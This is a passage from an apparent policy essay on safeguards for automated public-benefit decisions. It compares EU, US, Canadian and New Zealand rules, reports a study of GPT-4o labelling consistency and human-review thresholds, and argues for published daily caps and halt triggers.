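A stronger remedy would be to write a test case for each change in the law, using facts that could lead to different outcomes under the old and new rules. When "must cancel" became "may cancel", the government's own example was a jobseeker who missed a morning appointment but came in later that day. Testing that case would have shown that the software didn't let officials keep the payment going if they accepted that the person had no reasonable excuse. DEWR says it is now testing and mapping every process that might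 affect a person's payment, which could reveal such gaps.

The Ombudsman also recommended a plan for large-scale errors, with the option to repay people in bulk instead of case by case. People still have to apply under the current compensation scheme.

### What current rules require

Other governments have more specific rules, but none of the four compared here caps the number of adverse actions a working system may take.

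| | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | New Zealand's benefit-agency standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law; main duties start in December 2027 | Binding instruction to federal agencies | Binding policy for most federal departments | Required by statute; applies to one ministry |
| Covers software that only follows human-written rules | No | No | Yes | Yes |
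| Limit on speed or scale | None | Only for pilots that seek an exemption | None | None |
| Means of stopping | Stop function; user must suspend a risky system | Fail-safe where practicable; agency must stop using a non-compliant system | Backup plans for higher-impact systems | None required |
| Review after failure | Provider must report and investigate serious incidents | Continuing monitoring | Scheduled monitoring | Monitoring, and a compliance review at least every three years |
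| Result of a breach | Fines, but each country decides how far they apply to public bodies | Loss of permission to use the system; no fine | Measures that the Treasury Board considers appropriate | None specified |

The second row matters most for the cases in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. None of those systems needed a learned model, so the EU Act and the US memorandum probably would not have covered them.

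For systems that do count as AI, the EU Act is the most demanding of the four. It treats software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide whether people get essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Under Article 14, a person must be able to halt the software in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar, but the Act doesn't define a safe state for cases where a family's payment has already stopped.

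Article 26 requires an organisation to stop using a high-risk system if there is reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Authorities can also order that a system be withdrawn. None of the other three sets of rules gives an outside regulator that power.

Of the new rules, Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an incident review. The provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, then investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could hide the cause. A mass suspension of benefits would count as a serious incident if it breached EU rules that protect fundamental rights, but it is unclear whether financial loss alone would qualify.

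An amending regulation in 2026 delayed these protections by moving the EU's main duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Article 73 was not part of the postponed chapter, but it has little practical effect until the high-risk category applies. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

The memorandum M-25-21 applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must test and monitor these systems and offer a human review or appeal where appropriate. If a system doesn't meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Someone who loses a benefit because an agency broke these rules can't sue under the memorandum itself.

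Canada's directive sorts systems into four levels by likely impact and requires a human to make the final decision at the top two. Like the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions, this requirement is weak if the official simply accepts what the software recommends. But the directive also requires departments to assess a system before launch and publish the result, so outsiders can compare the assessment with what happens later.

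### New Zealand's standard and the winter payments

The New Zealand standard took effect on May 7, 2026, a week after a staff member first asked about the missing winter payments. The standard, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), requires automated decisions to be lawful and to match the intention of the policy. The suspensions were lawful but did not match the policy's intention, and they continued for another 14 weeks after the standard took effect.

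Its duties apply mainly when the ministry proposes to automate a decision, so it may not have covered a long-established annual check. Where it does apply, it still lets a faulty process keep running. If monitoring finds a problem, the ministry can add substantial human involvement or correct the fault "as soon as practicable". Until then, the "Business Owner", the official accountable for the process, accepts all the risks, though pensioners are the ones who can go without heating.

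The standard has one unusually good provision on appeals, which requires that human reviewers have the power to look beyond the details of the automated decision. A reviewer could therefore ask whether a result made sense even if the software had correctly applied a badly written law.

MSD's published examples of automated decisions are fairly harmless, such as restarting a jobseeker's benefit when the person meets every condition. The ministry could keep the standard's requirements light for decisions like these and require a halt when monitoring shows that a process is wrongly stopping payments.

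### What happens after a failed check

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) examined 37 documents on checking AI in public services, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU institutions. Both sets call for testing and human oversight. But the UK documents seldom specify what should happen when a system fails a check, and they leave pausing or stopping a tool to guidance instead of binding rules.

Some rules do set out consequences for breaking them. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions can face disciplinary action for breaking its AI security policy, and a public body that discriminates can face legal action. But these sanctions apply only to breaches of particular duties, so a system can give too many wrong answers without leading to either.

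The UK documents also give little guidance on how well a system has to perform. A government testing framework gives an example in which reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That rate might be fine for software that summarises letters, but if it applied to the 28,800 suspensions in the original example, nearly 5,760 people could be wrongly cut off.

Yorke notes that the two samples are not fully comparable, because the EU sample includes a major statute while much of the UK sample is guidance. Yorke coded the documents with help from AI tools and checked every entry, but no second researcher coded them independently. The study also covers the requirements and recommendations in the documents, not what public bodies do.

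An experiment in the same study shows how much a loosely written rule can leave undecided. Yorke had an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, using eight versions of the instructions and output format. Each version agreed with human coders between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time, but the label for 24.3% of the questions depended on the version. If benefits software behaved like this, two versions with the same accuracy could cut off different people's benefits.

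Yorke then applied the kind of rule that UK guidance recommends, which sends uncertain answers to a human. Any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 went to review. Depending on the version, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41% of answers, or about 11 to 490 questions. In the version that flagged the fewest, the score may have been taken before the model settled on its answer, so it may not have measured confidence in that answer. An agency using that version could still truthfully say that a person reviews every uncertain case.

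### Flexible principles or fixed limits?

Supporters of flexible principles argue that an agency knows its own work better than a legislator. A cap of 50 suspensions a day would be strict for a programme with millions of recipients and useless for one with a few thousand. Limits written into law can also go out of date. Yorke draws on research into "management-based regulation", in which the law requires organisations to control a risk but lets them design the controls. On this view, leaving the design to the agency is reasonable if the agency has to justify its choices and outsiders can examine them.

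The Human Technology Institute adds that rules for government automation should generally be technology-neutral. The failures in Australia strongly support this, since a law limited to AI would have missed them. A technology-neutral rule can still set a fixed limit, such as requiring an official to consider a person's reply before that person loses a benefit, whether the agency uses a spreadsheet or a language model.

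The case for fixed limits starts from the fact that an agency applying a principle often gains from reading it generously. CYDA (2025), an Australian organisation for young people with disabilities, made a related complaint about Services Australia's draft AI ethics policy. It said that phrases such as "minimising harm and maximising benefit" can be vague unless the policy specifies whose harm and benefit count, and on what evidence.

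Breaches of a fixed limit are also much easier to prove. If the limit is 50 suspensions a day, a journalist or a court can see that the agency made 51. Showing that its monitoring was not "proportionate" could take experts and years of argument. But an agency may treat a limit as a target, or follow it while ignoring a fault the limit doesn't cover.

The EU's trading rules combine the two approaches by requiring an automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions but letting each firm choose the number. A law on public enforcement could likewise require every agency to publish a daily cap and a maximum error rate before launch, and to halt if it exceeds either. The law could also require an outside auditor to approve these numbers, so that an agency couldn't set them too high to ever trigger a halt. Without approval, a strict default would apply, such as a limit of 100 adverse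 actions followed by a review of every case.

DEWR could still add such a clause to its draft. If the clause had been in place in 2022, a review of the first 100 cancellations would have come less than three months after the law changed. Reviewers would have needed to check each case against the new law rather than the department's business rules, which contained the mistake.
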